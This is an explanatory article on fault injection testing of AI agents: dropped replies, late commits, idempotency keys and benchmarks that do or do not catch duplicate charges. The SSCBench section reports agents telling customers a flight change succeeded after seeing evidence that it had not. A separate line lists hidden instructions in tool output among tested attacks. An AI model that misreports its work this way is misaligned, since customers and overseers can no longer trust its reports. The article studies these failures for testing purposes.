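# Fault injection testing of AI agents: crashes, timeouts and partial failures

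## What can go wrong between an agent and the tool it calls?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that turns some of the model's output into actions, such as charging a card, sending an email or changing a database record. Fault injection means deliberately causing a specific failure at a specific point to see how a system behaves. Engineers testing an agent might cut off a reply, delay a request or crash the agent partway through a task. They then check the effects outside the agent, for example whether a customer paid once, twice or not at all.

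Fault injection comes from distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines cooperate by exchanging messages. Messages can get lost, and one machine can crash while the others keep running. An agent that calls a billing service over a network is also a distributed system, with a language model making the call instead of an ordinary program.

### The tool-call loop

Suppose a software company uses an agent to handle subscription renewals, and an employee asks it to renew one customer for another year at $1,200. The model answers with a structured message that names a tool, say `create_charge`, and gives a customer number, an amount and a description as arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model only emits the request, and other code carries it out and returns the result to the conversation. Much of that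 code is the agent harness, the software around the model that sends its tool calls, returns the results and may also retry calls or save the agent's state. The model then uses the result to write its next message, perhaps a second tool call to email the receipt, and the process repeats until the task ends.

A tool usually returns text. In a sample weather query from the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, the request names the tool and the city, and the reply contains a few lines with the temperature and conditions, plus a flag for whether an error occurred. A reply about a $1,200 charge can take the same form. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that each request also has an identifier, so that the harness can match the result to it. This identifier is meant for use within the conversation. Unless the harness passes it on, the billing service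 never receives it and cannot use it to recognise a repeated request.

Repeating a weather query causes only a short delay, but repeating a write, meaning a tool call that changes something outside the agent, can make the same change twice.

### Where one call can break

The renewal passes through several stages between the model's request and the agent's next saved state, and a failure at each leaves the customer in a different position. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted tool calls at such points in a purpose-built agent runtime. Xu injected crashes before the action took effect, and after it took effect but before the runtime recorded it. Xu also withheld replies after the action took effect.

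A call can fail before the service acts on it. The harness may crash before sending the request, the network may drop it, or an overloaded service may reject it. In each case, the customer has paid nothing. If the service returns a clear refusal, such as "too many requests", the harness can safely wait and try again. If the request was lost, the harness waits until its timer runs out and reports a timeout.

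A failure can also come during the change. To renew a subscription, the service often has to charge the card, move the end date and issue an invoice. If it stops after the charge, the customer has paid $1,200 for a subscription that will still lapse. A database can ensure that either all of its own changes happen or none do, but it can't include the charge in that guarantee because the card network is a separate system. The service may also be so slow that the harness times out while the request is still in progress, and the charge goes through afterwards. This is called a late commit. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) includes one among the faults in its simulated services, with the commit landing 90 seconds after the request.

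If a fault occurs after the tool makes a change but before its reply arrives, the acknowledgement can be lost. For example, a payment service might charge a card, but the harness never receives the confirmation. The record can also be lost after the reply arrives. If the harness receives "payment succeeded" but crashes before saving the conversation to disk, the restarted agent resumes from a history with no record of the charge.

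Redelivery is another fault, and it produces no error. Messaging software often resends a message if it gets no confirmation that the first copy arrived, and sometimes both copies arrive. The service then charges the card twice, while the harness records a single success.

With no safeguard in place, the $1,200 renewal comes out as follows:

| What happened | What the agent receives | Charged at first | Charged after a retry |
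|---|---|---|---|
| Request lost on the way | Timeout | $0 | $1,200 |
| Service still working when the timer ran out | Timeout | $0, then $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Card charged, service stopped before extending the subscription | Timeout or server error | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Card charged, reply lost | Timeout | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Reply received, harness crashed before saving it | No trace of the reply after restart | $1,200 | $2,400 |
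| Request delivered twice | Success | $2,400 | No reason to retry |

A timeout shows only that no reply came within the time allowed. The cause could be a lost request, a slow charge or a lost reply. Li formalizes this ambiguity as observation equivalence. Two hidden states of the world are equivalent for a given response if that response is equally probable under both, and if every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. A general server error (HTTP status 500) can leave the outcome of the write just as uncertain, because the service may fail before the charge or after it, while composing the reply.

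The agent still has to decide whether to retry. Suppose the charge went through in 30 of every 100 timeouts on this call. No rule based on the timeout alone can then avoid both double charges and missed renewals. Always retrying charges 30 customers twice, and never retrying leaves 70 without a renewal.

### What a network can promise

Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide*, a manual for software that calls procedures on other machines, lists the three standard options for how many times the requested work may run. Under at-most-once semantics, the work runs once or not at all. A sender that never repeats a request gets this guarantee, provided the transport doesn't duplicate the request. Under at-least-once semantics, the sender repeats the request until a confirmation arrives, so the work runs one or more times. Under exactly-once semantics, the work runs one time, which is what the customer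 with the $1,200 renewal would want.

A network alone cannot guarantee exactly-once delivery. The harness must receive a confirmation before it can safely stop resending a message, but the confirmation can also get lost. Confirming the confirmation doesn't solve the problem, because that message can get lost too.

Even if the network delivers every request exactly once, a crash inside the service can cause an action to be skipped or repeated. Suppose the service keeps a list of finished requests so that it can resume after a crash. If it marks a request as finished before charging the card, a crash between the two steps means the card is never charged. If it charges the card first, a crash before it marks the request as finished means the restarted service charges the card again. Combining both steps in one all-or-nothing database change prevents these errors, but only when the effect and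 the list are in the same database, which is not the case for a card payment or an email. Brooker (2014), writing about message queues advertised as exactly-once, knew of no good general solution for all side effects and suspected that none exists. Brooker added that the simplest remedy that works in practice is to design the task so that repeating it does no harm.

### Idempotent operations and keys

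An operation is idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Setting a subscription's end date to 31 December 2027 is idempotent, but extending the subscription by twelve months is not, because a repeat gives the customer a second free year. Some writes are easy to rephrase as idempotent operations. A charge of $1,200 cannot be rephrased this way, because two identical charges may be a mistake or two separate purchases, and the amount and customer number are the same in both cases.

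An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service can recognize repeats and carry out the request only once. Li modeled the simulated billing service on the rules that the payment company Stripe sets out in *Idempotent requests*. The caller creates the key, preferably a long random string. Once the work begins, Stripe's older interface, API v1, saves the status code and body of the response under that key. If the reply gets lost and the caller repeats the request with the same key, Stripe returns the saved response without charging the card again. If the repeated request has the same key but different parameters, such as $1,300 instead of $1,200, Stripe rejects it.

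Stripe's API v1 also replays failures. After a 500 error, every retry with the same idempotency key returns the same 500, so an agent can't complete the renewal just by repeating the request. (In the newer API v2, Stripe tries to finish failed or partly finished work and returns an updated response.) If a request fails validation or conflicts with another one running at the same time, Stripe saves no result under the key, and the agent can send the request again.

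Idempotency keys also expire. Stripe may discard them once they are at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request that reuses the key as new. Keys at the subscription-billing service Chargebee expire after 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. If an agent hits a timeout, waits an hour for a manager's approval and then retries with the original key, it is still protected against repeating the operation with Stripe but not with Chargebee.

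A tool's contract sets out whether its writes accept a key and what callers can expect about repeats, status queries and delays. Many contracts guarantee little. Li simulated six services based on common production practice, and in the standard set-up only billing and one of the social platforms accepted keys. Requests to send an email, open a ticket or start a software deployment did not.

### Checking afterwards, and making amends

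Without an idempotency key, the agent's natural response to a timeout is a read-back, a query that checks whether the write took effect. The agent looks up the customer's recent charges and retries only if the $1,200 charge is missing.

This works when the query reads the same up-to-date record that the write changed. Large services often answer queries from copies or search indexes that catch up later, so these reads are only eventually consistent. If the copy runs two minutes behind, a query ten seconds after the charge finds nothing, and an agent that trusts the empty list charges the card again. Li built this kind of delay into the simulated mail service, where messages appear in a search of the Sent folder only after 120 seconds. Waiting out the delay solves that problem, but not the late commit, where a query finds nothing until the original request takes effect. Li proves that no amount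 of checking can rule out a duplicate in that case unless the caller knows the longest time a request may stay in progress.

Once a duplicate exists, the only remedy is compensation, a later action that offsets an earlier one. Refunding the second $1,200 corrects the customer's balance, but the second charge may already have overdrawn the account, and both entries stay on the statement. Li therefore still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. An apology is the closest thing to compensation for an email sent to the wrong list.

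### Where these ideas come from

Most of these problems were known long before language models. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a system built at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center that let a program call a procedure on another machine almost as if it were local. The system guaranteed that if a call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the system reported a failure, the procedure had run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

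To remove duplicates within a call, the system gave each request an identifier made up of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number. The receiving machine discarded any request whose number was not higher than the last one from that process. The idempotency key descends from this identifier. Birrell and Nelson also set no time limit on a call, so the caller waited as long as the other machine kept answering occasional probes. A harness that gives up after 30 seconds doesn't know whether the call ran, a problem their callers faced only after a crash or a broken connection.

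Compensation is also an older idea. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting long database transactions, which held up shorter ones, into sequences of smaller transactions. The system would guarantee that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part already done. An agent's task of charging, extending and emailing is a similar sequence, but it usually lacks that guarantee.

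The streaming company Netflix popularised the practice of deliberately breaking live systems. *The Netflix Simian Army* (Netflix, 2011) describes Chaos Monkey, a tool that shut down randomly chosen servers during business hours so that engineers, who stood by to repair the damage, could practise recovering from failures. A companion tool, Latency Monkey, is closer to what agent testers do now. It delayed messages between services, and a long enough delay simulated a dead service without shutting it down.

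Six years later, *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned the practice into a method with four principles: state a hypothesis about the system's normal measurable behaviour, vary real-world events, run the experiment in production, and automate it to run continually. Netflix's main measure was the number of videos users started each second. To test whether streaming would continue without a minor service, engineers would make that service's requests fail for a small group of users and compare the group's rate of video starts with that of a control group.

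That kind of measure works badly for agents that handle money. Basiri and colleagues suggest counting an online shop's completed purchases per second, but an agent that charges every customer twice would raise that figure. A test for duplicates has to count the effects of each task separately.

### When a language model writes the retry

In Birrell and Nelson's system, the caller's software resends a request it already holds. An agent harness can do the same, repeating a failed call before the model receives any error. But if the harness passes the timeout to the model as text, the model writes a new request for the next attempt. This is useful because the model can also look up the customer's charges, wait, or ask a person, while a simple retry loop can only repeat the call.

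When an agent retries a call, it can also change the request, for example by replacing "Annual renewal" in the description field with "Subscription renewal 2027". If the reworded request carries the original idempotency key, Stripe returns an error. This protects the customer from a second charge, but the agent sees a failed charge when the first one may have succeeded. If the request has a new key or no key, Stripe processes it as a second charge of $1,200. The usual safeguards assume that the caller repeats its request exactly, and *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent restarted from a saved state breaks that assumption.

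The problem seems to be rarer in a running conversation. When Li gave every write in the simulated services a key and delayed the original request, agents retried with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries produced a duplicate. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the write took effect twice. The more common mistake was sending the first attempt without a key. Of the 56 retries that followed such an attempt, 68% produced a duplicate.

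## How are faults injected into an agent, and when is the test valid?

To find out what an agent does after a lost reply, a tester first has to make a reply go missing. There are several places to do this, and the choice limits what the test can show. For the $1,200 subscription renewal, the options are:

| Where the fault goes | Example | What the test can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
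| Tool response | Replace the receipt with a timeout message, or change the amount on it | How the agent handles errors and wrong data | Whether a retry does harm, if the tool never ran |
| Service behind the tool | Charge the card, then drop the reply | Duplicate, missing and half-finished changes | Crashes of the agent itself |
| Model's API | Delay or cut off the model's output | How the harness copes with a failing model | Uncertainty about whether a charge went through |
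| Messages between agents | Lose the note that the card is already charged | Whether one agent repeats another's work | Faults in the tools |
| Running process | Kill the harness just after the receipt arrives | What the agent still has on record after a restart | How a running agent handles an error |
| Model's weights | Flip bits in the stored numbers that make up the model | Whether damaged memory changes the agent's choices | Faults in the tools |

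Wrapping the tool call is usually easiest, because the tester needs no access to the service or the model. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a toolkit with hooks at model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The toolkit labels each injected fault in the log so that nobody mistakes a deliberate delay for a natural one. AgentChaos alters only replies from the model's API, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tests only faults in messages between agents.

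Chaos Mesh and LitmusChaos deliberately break parts of server clusters. According to *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), they are meant to check whether a system withstands a fault. A tester who wants to know how an agent responds to the fault has to add a way to score its response.

Testing a restart requires actually stopping the process, as Xu did. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) cites another crash test, Rubicon, in which agents' reports of completion did not reveal duplicated effects.

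### Fake errors and dropped replies

A tester can inject a timeout in two ways that look the same to the agent. With a fake error, the injector intercepts the agent's request to charge a customer's card $1,200, never forwards it, and returns a timeout. The customer has paid nothing, so the agent should retry. With a dropped reply, the billing service charges the card, but the injector discards the receipt and returns the same timeout. Retrying then charges the customer another $1,200. An agent that always retries will look reliable in a test that uses only fake errors.

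Many injectors produce only fake errors. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a proxy between agents and servers that use the Model Context Protocol. When the proxy injects an error message or an endless hang, it doesn't contact the real server. These faults work well for testing whether an agent gives up or invents an answer, but they can't cause a duplicate charge, because the failed request never reaches the server.

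*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lists five points at which a fault can affect a write: before the change, during it, after the change but before the reply arrives, after the reply but before the agent saves it, and during a compensating action. The paper tests the first three. When the fault came before the change, no recovery method produced duplicates in the runs where the agent was able to do the task. When the fault came between the change and the reply, a harness that simply retried produced duplicates in 53% of trials.

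Li built pairs of simulated worlds to isolate this difference. The write took effect in only one world of each pair, but both worlds returned byte-identical timeout messages and advanced the simulated clock by the same amount. Li also checked that nothing else revealed whether the write had taken effect. Agents' first actions after the timeout agreed 87% of the time across matched pairs and 82% of the time between two runs of the same world, so the agents evidently could not tell the paired worlds apart.

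A fault in the service can also look different depending on which system the agent checks. *FinalityBench* (2026) feeds the history of each order to four simulated systems: a payment processor, a ledger, a bank and a company's resource-planning software. If a settlement message arrives twice, the ledger records the money twice, but the processor overwrites "settled" with "settled" and keeps no trace of the duplicate. An agent that reads only the processor therefore cannot detect it.

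### How ReliabilityBench injects a fault

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. The injector wraps every tool call and works as follows:

1. The agent calls a tool, for example to create an order.
2. The injector draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to select a fault or no fault.
3. If it selects no fault, the tool runs and the agent gets the real result.
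4. If it selects a fault that a retry can cure, such as a brief timeout, it returns an error message and the tool doesn't run.
5. If it selects a fault that a retry can't cure, such as outdated data, the tool runs and the injector alters the response.

Every timeout in this scheme is therefore a fake error. Agents passed 98.75% of the episodes in which timeouts were the only fault, and Gupta interpreted this as robust retrying. But retrying was always safe in those episodes, so the figure doesn't show whether retrying the same way would charge a customer twice.

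Gupta classes a hard rate limit, such as a suspended account, as a fault that a retry can't cure. Taken literally, step 5 of the published algorithm would then carry out the order but return a refusal to the agent, which amounts to an accidental dropped reply. The hard rate limit appears only in the heaviest preset, which Gupta did not run.

ReliabilityBench varies three things: the number of times each task is run (*k*), the wording of the task (ε) and the fault intensity (λ), which sets how often tool calls fail. The agent must succeed in all *k* runs of a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each run, would pass two in a row 81% of the time. At ε = 0.1, Gupta swapped in synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the instructions. At ε = 0.2, the task also contained irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases. The agent could take different steps as long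 as the final state was correct, such as a confirmed booking for the right passenger.

Together these give what Gupta calls a reliability surface, *R*(*k*, ε, λ), the average chance that an agent succeeds *k* times in a row at rewording level ε and fault level λ. Gupta measured it for *k* = 2, three levels of ε and two of λ. With 20 tasks and two agent designs, each model ran 480 episodes.

The tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date. Some of them also come from very few episodes. Gupta reported that rate limits did the most damage, with a pass rate of 93.75% against 96.25% for a mixture of faults. Each condition had 80 episodes, so the difference is two passes, 75 against 77.

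### The chance of meeting a fault

If each call fails independently with probability *p*, a run of *n* calls has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a 20% failure rate per call, a run of ten calls has an 89% chance of at least one fault. At 1%, a run of fifty calls still has a 39% chance. A low failure rate can therefore matter a great deal in long tasks, but a short test at the same rate would mostly measure fault-free runs.

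Gupta's preset for λ = 0.2 actually makes 17.5% of calls fail. Scheduling tasks took about two calls on average, so only about a third of runs would include a fault. Travel tasks took about five, which raises the share to about 62%. A comparison between the two kinds of task therefore partly reflects how many faults each received.

A run can also hit a fault without hitting the one that matters. Suppose a renewal takes ten calls, nine harmless queries and one charge. If each call has a 20% chance of failing, 89% of runs hit at least one fault, but the charge fails in only 20%. Li instead attached each fault to a chosen write, so every run that reaches that write is informative.

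Independence is also a strong assumption, because some faults pass in a moment while others last until someone repairs the service. Iannillo and colleagues estimated the mix from 57,240 discussion threads in 1,774 public code repositories for MCP servers. About 91% of the failures they could classify were permanent. They treat this mix as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday failure rates, because people rarely report a single lost message. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that fired in their experiment were not permanent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about brief timeouts, the faults where retrying is most tempting.

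### Replaying a recorded run

Random faults make it hard to repeat a particular failure and test a repair. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses a recording instead. The agent first completes the task with its real tools while AgentCheck stores every response with the call's tool, arguments and position. The agent then repeats the task, and AgentCheck answers each matching call from the recording but alters one response. If the agent reacts by making calls that are not in the recording, those calls go to the live tools.

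The developer can then add a safeguard, such as an automatic retry, and run the agent against the same fault again. If every check that failed before now passes, AgentCheck reports a confirmed fix, which applies only to that fault in that scenario.

AgentCheck has 12 fault types: four execution failures, such as timeouts and refused permissions; four kinds of bad data, such as stale or contradictory answers; and four attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's output. Mazumder and Lia ran five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each fault type, and gave every agent the same fixed responses. The best agent, built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 scenarios, and the weakest, built on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77.

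Replay works well for queries but is harder to use with writes. Suppose the recorded run charged the customer $1,200. In the replay, AgentCheck turns the receipt into a timeout, and the agent looks up the customer's charges. The recording has no such lookup, so the request goes to the live service. If the tester has not reset the service, the agent finds the charge from the recorded run, as it would after a dropped reply. After a reset, it finds nothing, as it would if the original request had been lost. The tester has to decide which of these situations to test and set up the service to match. Because the recorded run makes real calls, Mazumder and Lia advise using live comparisons only with read-only tools or isolated test servers.

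### Whether the fault fired

A fault can only affect a run if the agent reaches it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and injected one fault per run. Timeouts fired in 99% of the runs meant to contain one. Removing a tool took effect in only 71% of the runs meant to contain that fault, because in the others the agent never called the tool at the relevant stage. Kraishan excluded the runs in which no fault fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920 for analysis.

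In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, the agent encountered no fault in 55 of 450 runs. In 29 of these, it made no tool call. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Without checking the log, one could mistake that score for excellent fault tolerance.

Leaving out runs without a fault can bias the results, since the agent's choices determine which runs remain. Iannillo and colleagues reported that task-completion scores fell by 60% across all runs and by 67% across only those with a fault. The 60% figure measures the effect on users when faults are present, including users whose agent happens to avoid them. The 67% figure is closer to the damage a fault does when it occurs, although it excludes agents that avoided their tools.

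The injector also needs testing. Kraishan ran a self-test on every task to confirm that fault-free runs stayed fault-free, that each fault fired exactly once, and that corrupting a response did not change the underlying data. To check whether the proxy itself was causing trouble, Iannillo and colleagues ran their agents through it with all faults switched off and found no clear change in scores.

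### Matched worlds and fault-free twins

To compare two agents fairly, the tester has to give both the same customers, prices and faults. Li generated each world from a seed (a starting number for the random choices) that depended on the task and the fault but not on the model. If an agent sent a malformed request, it received the service's real error, and the fault was applied to the next valid attempt instead. Otherwise the agent could have used up the fault on a request that would have failed anyway.

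When a test injects faults call by call, agents run with the same random seed may still face different numbers of faults. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, one agent framework encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run and another encountered 1.8, largely because the first made more calls. The first framework's lower scores could reflect worse error handling or just more errors to handle.

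The way an error reaches the model can change the result. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, kept the guidance about an error the same but varied where it appeared in the conversation and whether the failed call stayed in the history. When they removed the failed call, Llama models became much worse at deciding when to stop and tell the user about the problem. Keeping the call and putting the guidance in a new user message avoided this. A test that compares two models in different harnesses may therefore be measuring how the harnesses present errors.

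Running each trial without the fault as well shows whether the agent could otherwise do the task. Sah and colleagues ran each of 2,880 trials twice with the same seed, once with a fault and once without. The agents succeeded in 2,406 of the fault-free runs and 1,124 of the faulted ones. That is a 39% success rate across all faulted runs, but dividing by the 2,406 trials in which the fault-free run succeeded gives 47%, a better measure of recovery. The agents failed one storage task in all 240 fault-free runs, so the fault can't be blamed for their failures on that task.

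One fault-free twin run may still be too few, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, the agent matched its fault-free run 59.6% of the time. That drop is within ordinary variation, but comparing 59.6% with 100% would make timeouts appear to ruin four runs in ten. Of the four faults Kraishan injected, only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

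### How many runs are really independent

Li's 25,930 episodes came from twelve task templates. Runs of the same template tend to succeed or fail together, for instance because they all use a billing tool that accepts an idempotency key. A thousand more runs of one template therefore add much less information than a thousand new tasks would.

Li corrected for this with an effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of runs and *m* is the average number per template. ρ measures how similar runs of the same template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 1,200 runs are spread evenly over twelve templates, *m* is 100. With a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,200 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 110 runs.

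The correction can change a conclusion. Sah and colleagues found that adding idempotency keys raised the recovery rate from 43% to 53%, with 960 trials for each method. Those trials covered only twelve workflows, and only three of the services used the keys to remove duplicates. With the correction, the 95% interval for the improvement ran from 0 to 24 percentage points. Keys worked every time where the service supported them, but the average improvement depends heavily on which workflows the testers chose.

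### What the agent could have known

Two runs with the same fault can end in the same mistake for different reasons. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an airline agent. A customer asks for a different flight, and the injector blocks the change but lets the tool return a success message. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then looks up the reservation and finds the old flight. In another, the agent looks up the reservation first, finds the old flight, and still tells the customer that it has changed. Counting false statements scores both runs the same, although only the second agent had already seen evidence against its claim.

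He et al. argue that a test cannot support the claim that an agent "ignored the evidence" unless the evidence reached the agent before it used the false information. They require the evidence to come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty response and to concern the same item and request. The injector must not have altered the evidence to agree with the fault, and the evidence must be enough to contradict the fault, given what the agent already knows. For example, a catalogue of available shirt sizes does not refute a wrong size on an order until the agent knows which catalogue entry the customer bought.

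For every run, they then checked whether sufficient evidence arrived before or after the agent first used the affected fact in a message or tool call, or never arrived. They admitted a test case only if they could show a permitted sequence of calls that would have revealed the truth in time. They also required each model to solve the fault-free version first.

They tested five model configurations on retail and airline tasks, with 30 cases for each of four faults. The fault fired in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. For two of the faults, a wrong return date and a wrong payment type, the same response contained both the error and the evidence contradicting it, so the evidence always arrived in time. In their main analysis, agents still relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs and on the wrong payment type in 89 of 150.

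The results differed for the blocked flight change, where agents saw the evidence only if they looked up the reservation. Agents relied on the false success message in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 17 of those runs they had seen the evidence beforehand, in 27 they saw it afterwards, and in 57 they never saw it. The 72% rate is a sound measure of how often the false message spread into the agents' work, but only the 17 runs show agents going against evidence they already had.

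The split also changes the comparison between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false message in every run. DeepSeek never saw the contradicting reservation in its 30 runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra saw it in most of its 25, but usually too late. The test therefore provides no evidence about how DeepSeek would respond to a contradiction. The cases also could not be assigned a condition in advance, because the condition sometimes changed when the same model repeated the same case. This happened in 11 of 89 groups of runs.

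Failing to look is arguably also a failure, since every admitted case gave the agent a way to check, but it calls for a different remedy. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to look up the reservation, the number of runs with a lookup fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and reliance on the false message rose from 76 to all 115. A reminder to check seems to help agents that would not otherwise look, but it would do little for an agent that has already seen the old flight and reports a change anyway.

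Recovery must be measured just as carefully. By the end of the run, the agent had stopped standing by its false claim in 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, but it still stood by the claim in 14 of the 17 where the evidence came early. These figures don't measure whether the customer got the new flight. He et al. therefore recommend reporting separately whether the agent avoided the error, whether it later changed its account, and whether it repaired the outside record.

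Automating this analysis is difficult. The paper evaluates several methods for finding the mistakes in transcripts, including language models acting as judges. One of the better methods identified 82% of the runs in which an agent relied on the false information, but found the exact step where this began in only 51%. It identified 9% of the cases in which contradicting evidence never arrived, so a tester who relied on it would undercount agents that never checked the information.

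The same reasoning applies to a second charge of $1,200. An agent that finds the first charge in the customer's account and charges again has ignored evidence. An agent can also make a duplicate charge without ignoring evidence, either because it queried an outdated copy and got an empty list or because its original request was still in progress. The service's records show one duplicate in each case, so the tester also needs the agent's transcript, with the time of each query, to tell the cases apart.

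## What do existing agent benchmarks record, and what do they miss?

Most benchmarks for tool-using agents assume that the tools work. They test whether an agent understands a request, picks the right tools and follows the rules, but no tool replies go missing during the test. Some would still detect that a customer had paid twice, because they check a simulated company's records at the end of each run.

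### Checking the final records

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for a simulated online shop and a simulated airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent changes orders and bookings through tools connected to a database. Each task's instructions allow only one correct outcome. A run passes if the final database matches that outcome and the agent has told the customer any required facts, such as an amount of money.

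This comparison would catch many duplicates. If an agent booked the same trip twice, the database would contain an extra reservation and the run would fail. But agents have little reason to repeat an action, because the tools always return a result, even if it is an error for an invalid request, such as one with an unknown payment method. The comparison could also miss some repeated actions. In the shop, customers can return or exchange a delivered order only once. A tool that enforces this rule would reject a repeated return, so an agent that retried blindly after a lost reply would still pass.

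Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^*k* ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at one task, the estimate for that task is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

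GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, eight successes in a row would have occurred 2% of the time (0.61<sup>8</sup>), so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Because the database behaves identically in every attempt and only the language models' text varies, pass^8 measures how consistent an agent is when its tools work. Gupta's ReliabilityBench also required every attempt to succeed, but applied this rule to runs with faults.

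The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), added a telecom helpdesk where the simulated customer also uses tools, such as an airplane-mode switch. A telecom run passes if the final state meets certain conditions, such as the phone having service, so a repeated action is caught only if it breaks one of them. If a lost reply led the customer to press the airplane-mode switch again, the phone would lose service and the run would fail. A second charge for the same data package would leave the phone working, so this kind of check would miss it.

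The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, came out in March 2026 and added banking tasks. An agent might have to open a dispute, freeze a card and issue a temporary credit, and the grade again depends on the updates to a simulated database. Sierra also corrected errors in the expected actions for older tasks. With this type of grading, an agent that does the right thing fails if the stored outcome is wrong.

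AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld checks the final database against several hand-written assertions for each task. If an agent paid a friend twice, the result would pass an assertion that a payment exists but fail an assertion that exactly one exists.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) grades calls by their syntax tree, which breaks a call into a function and its arguments. This shows whether a model can write a correct request, but not how it reacts when the request fails. The leaderboard also has multi-step tasks, and version 3 included 200 of them in its basic set. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) explains that success on these tasks depends on the final state of the simulated environment, so agents can take different routes. According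 to *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a model can score near the maximum on a category of single calls in version 4 and still fail the multi-turn tasks.

As Yao and colleagues describe it, ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate tools and expose safety risks when agents misuse them. It has no working tools, so a duplicate charge would exist only in the text that the model writes.

### Checking events along the way

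*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) grades what happens during a run as well as how it ends. Each of its 1,032 scenarios has milestones, events that must occur, and some also have minefields, events that must not. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message but the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones require the agent to turn the service on, look up the contact and send the message, and the message must then appear in the database. The score reflects how closely the run matches the milestones, but drops to zero if the agent triggers a minefield.

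This scenario contains a real tool failure. If the agent tries to send the message while the service is off, it gets a connection error. The message has definitely not gone out, so the agent can safely fix the setting and try again. Retrying after these errors helps and never does harm, as with the fake errors in many fault injectors. ToolSandbox also leaves out tools that act after they return, such as timers, so it does not test for late commits.

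ToolSandbox scores a run by finding the best match between the milestones and the successive states of the run. If an agent sends the same text message twice, the state just after the first message still matches, so the second would not lower the score. A test designer can prevent this with a guardrail, which checks that a database does not change between two milestones. ToolSandbox also saves a snapshot of its databases at every turn, which would let a tester find a duplicate that the agent later removed.

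### Adding faults to web tests

In WebArena, agents do tasks on copies of typical websites, such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. The sites run in a controlled environment with no deliberate failures. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds failures without changing the agent or the websites, by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error or hold back the scripts that make its buttons work.

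The faults greatly reduced the success of agents built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. On WebArena, the success rate fell from 12.4% to 3.7% with network errors and 5.3% with server errors. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, it fell from 42% to 2% with network errors but only to 30% with server errors. Kara and colleagues link the smaller drop to WebVoyager's harness, which was designed to send the agent to Google after an error.

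The WebArena agent also took fewer steps under network errors, an average of 3.2 instead of 12.6, and used about a fifth as much input text, because it gave up early. Telling it to refresh the page after a temporary error raised success to 7.1% with network errors and 9.0% with server errors.

Refreshing a page of search results is harmless, but refreshing after submitting an order may submit it again. WAREX's proxy changes replies on their way back from the website, so a shop may already have the order when the agent sees an error page. WAREX could therefore produce lost acknowledgements, but its grading would not reliably reveal duplicate orders because it doesn't count orders. It matches answers and page addresses for the WebArena runs and uses a language model for the runs on the other two benchmarks.

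*Beyond Success Rate* (Lewandowska) also adds faults to WebArena and to ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use online services. The injector never carries out the failed action, so a retry can't duplicate it. An agent counts as recovered if, for example, it identifies the problem and takes a plausible next step, so a blind retry could easily qualify.

The benchmarks compare as follows:

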